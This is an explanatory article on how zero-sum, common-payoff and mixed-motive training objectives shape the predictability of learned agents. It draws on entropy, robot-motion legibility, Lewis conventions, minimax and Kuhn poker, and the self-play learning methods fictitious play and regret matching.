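# How competitive and cooperative training objectives affect the predictability of learned agents

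## What it means for an agent to be predictable, and to whom

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays chess or a robot arm that clears a table. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. How well people and other agents can anticipate its behaviour depends partly on what the training rewarded, and it matters to anyone who plays against the agent, works beside it or supervises it. Work on this question comes from game theory, information theory, robotics and the philosophy of convention, which do not all use "predictable" in the same sense.

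### Agents and objectives

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, from what it has observed. Many agents acquire their policies through reinforcement learning: the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more probable. The training objective is the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase, usually the total reward expected over a whole game or task. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so the designer has to supply other agents for training. An easy way to do this is self-play, in which the agent trains against, or together with, copies of itself that improve as it does.

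*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) follows the field's traditional division of multi-agent settings into three kinds, according to how the agents' rewards relate. Under a zero-sum objective, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess. Under a common-payoff objective, all agents receive the same reward, as when two friends want to end up at the same restaurant and do not care which. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' rewards agree in part and conflict in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people whose phone call has dropped. Each would rather the other called back and paid, but would rather pay than not talk at all.

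### Four questions in one word

Someone who calls an agent unpredictable may be answering any of four questions.

- Does the agent randomize, given everything it knows? If a program tosses a simulated coin before each move, even a person with full access to its policy and its observations can only quote the odds.
- Can an observer who lacks the agent's private information foresee its action? A navigation system that has just learned of a closed road may choose a turn that baffles the passenger, with no chance involved.
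- Can an observer infer the agent's goal from its action? A robot arm that sets off toward a crowded table may give no clue, for the first second or so, about which object it will pick up.
- Can anyone say before training which behaviour will emerge? Two runs of the same training program may produce one robot that always passes people on the left and another that always passes on the right.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the literature has often blurred the differences. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveyed work on planning and found that researchers used the terms "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds another sense, treating predictability as whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its actual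 success. This helps a user decide when to check the agent's work but doesn't indicate what the agent will do.

### Dice and hidden information

The questions about randomizing and about foresight have a common unit of measurement. Entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about the next action. If each action *a* has probability p(a), then

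H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

An action that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely actions has 2. The conditional entropy H(A|O) is the average uncertainty about the action A that remains after the observer sees O.

Engineers already use entropy in this way. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) describes an agent that must complete a task while revealing as little as possible about its path. The observer knows the task and all the probabilities, and at each step can ask yes-or-no questions about where the agent went. The more the task restricted the agent's route, the lower the entropy was and the fewer observations the observer needed.

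Let A be the agent's action, O what the observer sees, and S what the agent knows besides. The observer's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

H(A|O) = H(A|O,S) + I(A;S|O).

The term H(A|O,S) is the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who saw everything the agent saw. It comes from randomness in the agent's choice, so no information about the situation can remove it. The conditional mutual information I(A;S|O) is how much the uncertainty would shrink if the observer learned S, which the agent sees and the observer does not.

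Suppose a delivery robot can use either the front or back door of a building. The front door is locked on half of days, and only the robot receives a message identifying those days. It goes to the back door when the front is locked and otherwise chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin. A neighbour who knows these habits but never sees the message should expect the back door with probability 3/4, so H(A|O) is about 0.811 bits. A caretaker who reads the message has no uncertainty on locked days and one bit on open days, so H(A|O,S) averages 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.311 bits are hidden information.

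| Robot's policy | Neighbour's uncertainty, H(A\|O) | Dice, H(A\|O,S) | Hidden information, I(A;S\|O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back if locked, coin toss if open | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Back if locked, front if open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss every day, message ignored | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that never tosses a coin is harder for the neighbour to predict than the robot that sometimes tosses one, and exactly as hard to predict as the robot that always tosses one. The difference between these two equally unpredictable robots would show only if the neighbour received the message, which would remove all the uncertainty about the deterministic robot and none of the uncertainty about the coin-tosser. An outside observer who finds an agent's actions hard to predict therefore cannot conclude that the agent randomizes.

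Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;S|O) is also the average amount that the action reveals about S to an observer who knows the policy. This matters for inferring goals, because the hidden information that makes an action hard to foresee also makes it informative once it has happened. When the deterministic robot heads for the back, the neighbour learns for certain that the front is locked. The neighbour learns nothing about the lock from watching the robot that tosses a coin every day.

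Entropy, as used here, assumes an observer who knows the policy's probabilities, but real observers have to learn them. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from a system's inherent randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having seen enough of it. Someone who understands a die perfectly still can't predict the next roll, because the remaining uncertainty is aleatory. In their experiment, participants saw twenty decisions by a simple program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predicted its decisions on new sentences, and then rated how predictable it was. When the experimenters added random noise to the program's word scores, the predictions got worse but the ratings did not fall. Explanations of the program's decisions shifted the ratings without changing how often people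 predicted correctly. The two noisy versions had only 25 participants each, and the ratings did carry some information about accuracy, so the study does not show that people's impressions are worthless, but it does show that they can't replace a test of how well people predict the system.

More observation does not always make an agent predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who sees an agent act in one domain and must predict what it would do after conditions change. Several different internal models of the world may fit the observed behaviour equally well but lead to different actions under the new conditions. In the paper's terms, an agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Even a deterministic agent may not be strongly predictable.

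### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two inferences that run in opposite directions, from a robot's goal to its motion and from its motion to its goal. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

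Their example is a robot arm about to grasp a green object that sits near a red one. The predictable motion is to reach directly for the green object, but for much of its length this looks like a reach toward the red one, so a person who has not been told the target has to wait to identify it. If the hand swings wide of the red object, the target becomes obvious almost at once, but nobody who knew the target would have expected the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting, which people make some effort to keep legible for others, while a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

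The mathematics behind the example is short. The observer assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths, where a cost function C (path length, say) defines efficiency. A whole path ξ then gets a predictability score of exp(−C[ξ]), so the cheapest path is the most predictable one. To guess the goal G from the part of the path seen so far, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) · P(G).

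The likelihood on the right is high if the path so far would be a sensible start for a robot heading to G. A direct reach is a sensible start toward either object, so the two probabilities stay close together. The wide swing is slightly wasteful for reaching the green object but very wasteful for reaching the red one, so an observer can tell that the robot is heading for the green one. A legible path gives up some efficiency under the true goal to look much worse under the false ones.

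Predictability and legibility do not conflict when there is only one plausible target, because the direct path is then both predictable and legible. In user studies, Dragan and Srinivasa found that some departure from the expected path was often necessary to convey intent, but that too much exaggeration confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. They therefore confined their planner to paths reasonably close to the expected one. Legibility also does not guarantee predictability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot whose target is plain can still startle people by jittering or abruptly replanning.

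The property an observer needs depends on what the observer already knows. Standard motion planners look for short, efficient paths, which suit a person who has been told the goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that a supervisor who has to correct a robot as it moves, and has not been told its goal, may struggle to work it out in time. Expectations also change with exposure. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people who spend long enough with a robot will come to expect its quirks. The wide swing of the arm would then be the predictable motion, but only for people who had seen it many times.

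### Conventions, and what the objective leaves open

We have not yet considered which behaviour will emerge from training. A useful idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* analysed how groups settle on one of several equally good ways of doing things. In the example of the two friends and the two restaurants, suppose each friend receives 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Both going to the first restaurant is a stable outcome, since neither gains by switching alone. Both going to the second is equally stable, and the payoffs give no reason to favour either.

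The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lewis's definition of a convention. A regularity R in a population's behaviour in a recurrent situation is a convention if and only if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge. Everyone conforms to R, expects everyone else to conform, and has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers general conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform. Everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some incompatible regularity R′ if at least all but one conformed to R′. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

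Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention, including the common-knowledge requirement, and it is doubtful whether a small neural network expects or knows anything in his sense. But the core of his account doesn't require that it does. *Convention for One* (2026), which still treats Lewis's account as the received view, takes the core to be that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. Trained agents can certainly have conventions in this sense, since they can settle on one regularity when another would have solved the same coordination problem as well.

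Suppose a designer trains two agents together on the restaurant game and they learn to meet every time. Each is now perfectly predictable to the other. A stranger who knows the game, the objective and that training succeeded, but has not watched the pair, still has a full bit of uncertainty about where they will meet if the two outcomes were equally likely to emerge. None of this uncertainty comes from the agents acting randomly. The decomposition covers this case too, with S representing how the training run happened to go. Watching the pair for one evening would remove the stranger's uncertainty about them, but would not help predict a pair from another run.

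Communication works the same way. In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals, and a receiver who sees only the signal must choose the act that fits the state. Either signal can stand for either state, so two opposite codes work perfectly. A receiver who shares the code can tell the state from the signal, but an outsider who doesn't know which code is in use cannot.

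However, some conventions are more arbitrary than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals by Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and by Cailin O'Connor, in which a convention's arbitrariness depends partly on how likely it was to emerge. If one restaurant is next door and the other is an hour away, hardly anyone will be surprised by where the friends end up. How well anyone can forecast the result of training therefore depends partly on the game.

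Predictability also depends partly on learning, since an agent may not pursue what its objective rewarded. Ji and colleagues cite agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents frequently ran to the end of the level and ignored it. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agents had learned a different goal that earned the same reward until the coin moved.

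### Two common beliefs

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues classify work on revealing goals and plans under cooperative settings and work on hiding them under adversarial ones, and they define hiding as the mathematical inverse of revealing. This pairing is natural for agents designed to reveal or hide. Most learned agents, however, are trained to earn a reward, and whatever they reveal or conceal is a by-product of earning it. People still tend to apply the pairing to these agents, believing that adversarial training yields random agents whose actions are hard to anticipate and that cooperative training yields agents whose behaviour is easy to read.

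## Which objectives call for randomness

In some games, a player who acts deterministically loses to any opponent who knows the player's policy, so the best policy is random. This is a good reason to expect adversarial training to produce random agents. But many conflicts do not require randomness, and even in those that do, an optimal player may need to randomize in only a few situations. Partners who share every reward do not need randomness if they can remember what they have seen. These results describe optimal play, which training may not reach.

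### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match and loses 1 to Odd if they differ. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is pure if it has no randomness and mixed if it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Either pure strategy in matching pennies loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

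Suppose Even plays heads with probability p and Odd plays heads with probability q. Even's expected payoff is then

u(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p is above 1/2, Odd's best response (the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent) is to play tails every time, and Even loses 2p − 1 per round on average. If p is below 1/2, Odd plays heads every time and Even loses 1 − 2p. Only p = 1/2 leaves Odd nothing to exploit, and by the same reasoning Odd must choose q = 1/2. This pair of strategies is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

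John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution of this kind. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out this result, the minimax theorem, for a table A of payoffs to the player who chooses the row. If y is the row player's mixed strategy and x the column player's, then

max_y min_x yᵀAx = v = min_x max_y yᵀAx.

The number v is the value of the game. On the left, the row player commits to its probabilities first, and the column player then responds to minimize the row player's payoff. On the right, the column player commits first. Because the two sides are equal, a player who has chosen the right probabilities loses nothing by announcing them, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret. If players could use only pure strategies, the equality would fail in matching pennies, where the left side would be −1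 and the right side +1.

This protection matters especially for computer programs. Koller and Pfeffer pointed out in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995) that an opponent can sometimes read a program's code or work out its strategy by testing it intensively.

When a player departs from the right probabilities, a best-responding opponent can gain more than the value of the game. The excess is the exploitability of the player's strategy, σ. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) writes it as |u\*(σ) − u\*|, where u\*(σ) is the best-response payoff against σ and u\* is the value. In matching pennies, a player who plays heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. If Even plays heads 60% of the time, Odd can win an average of 0.2 per round by always playing tails. Here exploitability measures how well an opponent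 can guess the next action, but in other games a completely predictable strategy can have an exploitability of zero.

The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium also have a surprising source. Suppose a sponsor raises Even's prize for matching on heads from 1 to 7, while Odd's payoffs stay the same, so that the game is no longer zero-sum. It would be natural to expect Even to play heads more often. But Even will mix only if heads and tails earn the same on average:

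7q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, so q = 1/5.

Odd therefore changes its mix and now plays heads only a fifth of the time. Even's probability stays at 1/2, because it has to make Odd indifferent between heads and tails, and Odd's payoffs have not changed. If Odd lost the 7 that Even wins, the game would be zero-sum again and Even would also play heads only a fifth of the time, because Odd would have more to lose on heads. Each player's mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, so an observer who knows only one agent's payoffs cannot calculate that agent's probabilities.

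### Conflict alone is not enough

Chess is as competitive as matching pennies, but it has an optimal strategy that uses no randomness. Koller and Pfeffer trace this result to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1913. The strategy can be found by backward induction. At each position one move from the end of the game, the player to move picks the best option, and the result gives that position a value. The player one step earlier can then choose among positions with known values, and so on back to the start. At every step some move is at least as good as all the others, so neither player needs to randomize. The same holds for games with dice, such as backgammon, because the players still see the whole current position and only the future is uncertain.

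Games like these have perfect information. An information set is the set of game situations that a player cannot tell apart when it must act, and under perfect information each set contains just one situation. Matching pennies lacks perfect information because neither player sees the other's coin before choosing. If Odd could look at Even's coin first, Odd would always choose the opposite side and win. Even would lose 1 whatever it did, so the predictable strategy "always heads" would be optimal for Even, with an exploitability of zero.

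Randomness can be useful when a player has something to hide, such as a card or a move made at the same time as the opponent's, but it isn't always necessary. *Game Theory Explorer* (Savani and von Stengel, 2014) analyses a simultaneous, non-zero-sum game in which the first player chooses top or bottom and the second chooses left or right. Depending on the second player's choice, the first player earns 5 or 3 from top and 6 or 4 from bottom. Bottom is better either way, so the first player picks it. The second player can foresee this and earns most by picking right. The only equilibrium is therefore deterministic, even though neither player sees the other's move.

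### A limit on how much players must mix

Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik (2014), in *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information*, connected the amount of hidden information to the number of actions a player needs to mix. The support of a strategy at an information set is the set of actions that it plays there with probability above zero. Their simplest case is a game in which all actions are public and the only secret is each player's type, such as a hand of cards, which chance selects at the start. If player i has |Θᵢ| possible types, the game has an equilibrium in which the support at every information set contains at most

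|Θ₁| + |Θ₂| + … + |Θₙ|

actions. In Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards out of 52, which makes 1,326 possible hands. For two players the limit is therefore 2,652 actions, while the no-limit version in a 2014 computer poker competition offered up to 20,000 in some situations. In the first betting round, before any shared cards appear, many hands differ only in their suits. Counting those as one leaves 169 kinds of hand and lowers the limit to 338.

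The proof starts from any suitable equilibrium and considers one point in the game as seen by an onlooker without private information. It multiplies the probability of each public action there by a constant, which can differ between actions but is the same for every hand the player might hold. Two sets of linear equations restrict these constants. One keeps the probabilities for each hand adding up to 1, and the other keeps the opponents' expected payoffs unchanged, so that they have no reason to play differently. If a system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution, it also has one with no more nonzero unknowns than equations. Actions whose constant is zero drop out of the strategy, so the player needs at most as many actions at that point as there are equations, and the number of equations grows only with the amount of hidden information.

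This is an upper limit, and often a loose one. In a two-player game with no hidden information, it allows two actions, although one is enough. It also doesn't guarantee little mixing when moves are simultaneous, because the general version of the theorem counts actions that opponents may have taken unseen. Zhang and Sandholm note that in some one-shot games, the only equilibria give every action a positive probability.

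### Where the uncertainty comes from in Kuhn poker

The limit does not help with very small games, but those can be solved exactly. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a deck of three cards, usually called the jack, queen and king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and draw a card. Player 1 can check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. After a check, player 2 has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call, by adding a chip, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

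Kuhn found that player 2 has one optimal strategy, while player 1 has a family of them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, describes each strategy in the family by a number α between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 opens with a bet with probability α when holding the jack, 3α with the king and 0 with the queen. If player 1 checks with the queen and player 2 bets, player 1 calls with probability α + 1/3. Whatever α is, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. When α is 0, player 1 never bets first, and the two players' strategies are as follows.

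| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens: probability of betting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Player 2 acts after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each cell is one information set. The player needs to randomize in only 3 of the 12, and in the other 9 their card determines the action.

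The mixed probabilities follow the same logic as in matching pennies. Player 2 bets with every king and a third of jacks, so when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, the odds are three to one that player 2 has the king. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, so it loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding. Player 1 calls with the queen just often enough that player 2 gains nothing by bluffing (betting with the jack) more or less often.

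The third mixed information set, where player 2 holds the queen and faces an opening bet, never arises when player 1 always checks. Player 2's probability of calling there still matters, because player 1's decision to check depends on it. Player 1 could profit by opening with a bluff if player 2 planned to call less than a third of the time, or by opening with a bet on the king if player 2 planned to call more often.

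An observer who knows both strategies can now work out how predictable player 2 is after a check. Because player 1 always checks first, the check reveals nothing about the cards. A spectator who sees no cards should expect a bet with probability

(1/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(1) = 4/9.

For a spectator who cannot see the cards, player 2's choice has probabilities 4/9 and 5/9 and an entropy of 0.991 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. A spectator who sees player 2's card is uncertain only when it is the jack. Player 2 then chooses with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. Player 2 holds the jack a third of the time, so the average is 0.306 bits. The difference of 0.685 bits, or about 69% of the first spectator's uncertainty, comes from the hidden card. Player 1's average uncertainty lies between that of the two spectators, because player 1's own card rules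 out one of the three cards player 2 might hold.

| Observer | Average uncertainty about player 2's action after a check, in bits |
|---|---|
| Spectator who sees no cards | 0.991 |
| Player 1, who sees only their own card | 0.856 |
| Someone who sees player 2's card | 0.306 |

Suppose that player 2 stopped bluffing and, after a check, bet only with the king. This strategy involves no randomness, but the spectator would still face 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the action, so bluffing adds only about 0.07 bits. Bluffing has a larger effect on how much the action reveals about the card, reducing it from 0.918 bits to 0.685. The main use of randomness here is to make the action reveal less about the card, and this benefits player 2. If player 2 never bluffed but otherwise played as before, player 1 could fold the queen to every bet and open by betting every king. Player 1 would then win 1/18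 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/9.

When α is strictly between 0 and 1/3, 5 of the 12 information sets require mixing, and when α is 1/3, 4 do. *AlphaExploitem* uses α = 1/3 for its reference opponent. A spectator would have 0.991 bits of uncertainty about that opponent's opening action, and none about that of a player with α = 0. Both strategies are optimal and have the same expected result against an optimal opponent, so in this game the zero-sum objective does not determine how predictable player 1 is.

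Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. Once the bet is at least twice the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start), neither player needs to randomize. Player 1 always checks and then calls only with the king, while player 2 bets only with the king. Bluffing now risks too many chips to be worthwhile, and the value of the game is zero. The cards are still hidden, so whether an optimal player must randomize depends on the bet size as well as on hidden information.

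### Why a team can do without randomness

Agents that all receive the same payoff don't need to randomize, even when some information is hidden from them. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) study a general model of such a team, in which each agent acts only on its own observations. They prove that over a finite number of steps, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic.

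The proof is short. Take any joint policy that involves randomness. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can make all its coin tosses before the game begins. It draws one complete deterministic plan, with an action for every history it might encounter, and then follows it. Kuhn showed in 1953 that this leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Let μᵢ(k) be the probability that agent i draws plan k, and hold the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ fixed. The team's expected return V is then

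V(μᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Σₖ μᵢ(k) V(k, π₋ᵢ).

This is a weighted average of the returns from the separate plans, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Agent i can therefore follow the best of its plans every time without lowering the team's return. Repeating this for each agent in turn removes all the randomness, and the team does at least as well as before. Since there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, one of them is best, and no random policy can beat it.

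The same step fails in matching pennies because Odd responds when Even switches to a deterministic plan. The payoff Even can guarantee is −|2p − 1|, which peaks at p = 1/2. A team's return, by contrast, is linear in each agent's probabilities, so it always has a maximum at one end. A team that also faces an opponent may still need randomness, because the opponent can respond to the team's plan.

The result still allows harmless randomness. If two actions serve the team equally well, an agent can choose between them at random, and the objective won't penalize it.

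### When one rule has to serve twice

The proof requires agents that can remember. The standard counterexample is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 1997. A driver on a motorway needs to take the second exit, but the two exits look the same and the driver can't remember having passed one. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is

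4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so tossing a biased coin beats both deterministic rules. The proof fails here because the driver uses the same probability twice, which makes the expected payoff a curve instead of a straight line. A driver who picked a complete plan at random in advance could only pick "always exit" or "always continue", and could not carry out "continue, then exit".

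Artificial agents often have limited memory, since storing a complete history takes a lot of space. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) represents each agent as a finite-state controller, whose memory is a fixed number of internal states. With enough states, deterministic controllers can come as close to the optimum as desired. When memory is limited, randomly choosing actions or moving between internal states may improve the team's return.

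Randomness can also help when several agents must share one policy, even if they all have perfect memory. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both taxis follow the same deterministic rule, they go to the same group and earn 1. If each tosses a fair coin, they earn 1.5 on average, which is the best any shared rule can do. If the taxis could follow different rules, each could be assigned its own group, and they would earn 2 without randomness.

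This exception matters in practice because agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning commonly share one policy, but it has limits. When both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, the fair coin becomes the worst shared rule, and the best one is deterministic. The taxis also have no reason to randomize once they can follow different rules. If both start with fair coins, the expected payoff rises when one taxi slightly favors the workers and the other equally favors the people going home. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, small, different changes to the agents' rules can improve on a locally optimal shared rule if and only if that rule involves randomizing.

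### Many optima and no way to choose

The proof for teams shows that a deterministic optimum exists, but there may be several. The taxi game and the restaurant game each have two. Lewis's signalling game with k states and k signals has k! (k factorial) perfect codes, which is 2 for two signals, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. All of these codes are deterministic and earn the maximum, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

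Zero-sum games such as Kuhn poker can also have many optimal strategies, but the choice among them can't cause a mismatch. By the minimax theorem, any optimal strategy for the row player earns at least the game's value, v, and any optimal strategy for the column player holds the row player to at most v. Any pair of optimal strategies therefore yields exactly v, even if the players have never played each other. Common-payoff games have no such guarantee, so an agent can be optimal with its own partner and still fail with another agent's partner. If one taxi follows its part of the first optimum and the other follows its part of the second, both drive to the same group and the team earns 1 instead of 2.

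### Mixing without coins

A player who mixes actions in equilibrium has no positive reason to keep to the right odds, because a player who preferred one action would take it. In matching pennies, for example, Even must play heads exactly half of the time to be safe, but if Odd does the same, every strategy earns Even the same payoff.

John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem shows how players can approximate a mixed equilibrium without deliberately randomizing. It supposes that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, for reasons only that player can see. Each player then almost always has a strict preference and follows it, but the opponent can't see these variations and so remains uncertain about what the player will do. As the variations shrink toward zero, the frequencies of the actions approach the probabilities in the original mixed equilibrium.

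The version of matching pennies with the sponsor's prize of 7 shows how this works. Before each round, let each player privately learn of a small bonus for playing heads, drawn evenly from between −ε and +ε and independent of the other player's bonus. A negative bonus is a penalty. In equilibrium each player plays heads whenever the bonus exceeds some threshold, and solving for the thresholds gives

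p = 1/2 + 3ε / (2(ε² + 10)) and q = 1/2 − 3 / (ε² + 10).

Neither player randomizes, but with ε = 1, Even plays heads about 63.6% of the time and Odd about 22.7%. With ε = 0.1, the figures are 51.5% and 20.0%, and as ε approaches 0 they approach 1/2 and 1/5, the probabilities in the original equilibrium.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that one player's private differences carry no information about the other's, and it can fail in exceptional games. It does not cover mixed strategies that include a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A player would stop using such an action if there were even a slight chance that the alternative would turn out better.

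Kuhn poker allows a simpler version of the same idea. Suppose the jack is red in a third of hands and black in the rest, and only the player holding it can see the colour. Player 2 could then bluff after a check exactly when the jack is red. Nothing would change for player 1 or for the spectator, who would still have 0.991 bits of uncertainty, but someone who saw both the card and its colour could predict player 2's action every time.

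## How self-play learns to randomize, and how it fails to

A player who has calculated a mixed equilibrium can follow it, since every action in the mix earns the same. A learning algorithm has more difficulty learning to randomize, because it changes its policy only when one action seems to earn more than another. Methods that do learn to randomize either combine many policies or add a reward for randomness to the objective, and the choice affects how predictable the trained agent is.

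### Why chasing reward leads in circles

Suppose Even and Odd learn matching pennies by gradient ascent, each repeatedly shifting its own probability of heads in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Let x and y be the amounts by which Even's and Odd's probabilities exceed 1/2. Even's expected payoff is 4xy and Odd's is −4xy, so a step of size η gives

x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y − 4ηx.

When Odd plays heads too often, Even shifts toward heads. Odd then does better by shifting toward tails, and Even follows. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

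x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

Unless both players start at exactly 1/2, every step takes them further from equilibrium, and they spiral outward until they reach pure strategies.

The problem also occurs in games other than matching pennies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically when an agent trains only against its current self in games with hidden information. Some other algorithms estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest value, so they cannot represent a mixed strategy. In *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues tested several kinds of self-play with PPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm that limits how far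 each update can move the policy, and found that the policies still went through cycles.

### Fictitious play and the average

George Brown's fictitious play (1951) makes use of the cycling. In each round, each player plays a best response to how often the opponent has played each action so far. In the run below, both players start with heads and repeat their last action if the opponent's record is tied.

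| Round | Even plays | Odd plays | Even's share of heads so far | Odd's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | 0.38 | 0.25 |
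| 100 | Tails | Tails | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | Heads | Heads | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Each player uses a pure strategy in every round, and only the averages approach 1/2. The individual moves become easier to guess because the runs of identical moves keep getting longer. Even plays tails in rounds 4 to 13, heads in 14 to 31, tails in 32 to 57 and heads in 58 to 91. An observer who always guessed that Even would repeat its last move would be wrong only five times in the first 100 rounds.

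The result of this training run depends on which policy the developer deploys. Even's strategy in round 100 is to always play tails, which has an entropy of 0 bits and an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Its average strategy over the 100 rounds plays heads 55% of the time, with an entropy of 0.993 bits and an exploitability of 0.1.

Another way to play an average of past policies, as Rudolph and colleagues note, is to draw one at random before each game and follow it to the end. If Even draws "always heads" or "always tails" with equal probability before every game, Odd faces one bit of uncertainty each time. If Even draws once and keeps the result for ten games, Odd faces one bit in the first game and none in the other nine. In both versions, someone who can see the draw can predict every move, so all the uncertainty counts as hidden information in the decomposition of entropy, even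 though it began with a random draw.

### Regret matching and its extension to poker

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, allows a learner to mix within a single round. The learner's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always playing that action. Let uₜ(a) be the payoff of action a against the opponent's play in round t, and uₜ(σₜ) the expected payoff of the strategy that the learner used. After T rounds,

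R_T(a) = Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(σₜ)].

The learner then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

σ_{T+1}(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R_T(b), 0).

If no regret is positive, it plays all actions with equal probability.

Suppose Even plays tails and Odd plays heads in the first round. Even loses 1, but heads would have won 1, so its regrets are 2 for heads and 0 for tails. It therefore plays heads for certain in the second round. If Odd now plays tails, the regrets become 2 and 2, and Even plays heads or tails with equal probability in the third round. If Odd plays heads in that round, the regrets become 3 and 1, and Even plays heads with probability 3/4 in the fourth.

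Even's probability keeps moving, but its average strategy is safe in the long run. For a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to exactly

(Even's largest regret + Odd's largest regret) / T.

Regret matching keeps regret from growing faster than the square root of T, so this sum falls toward zero.

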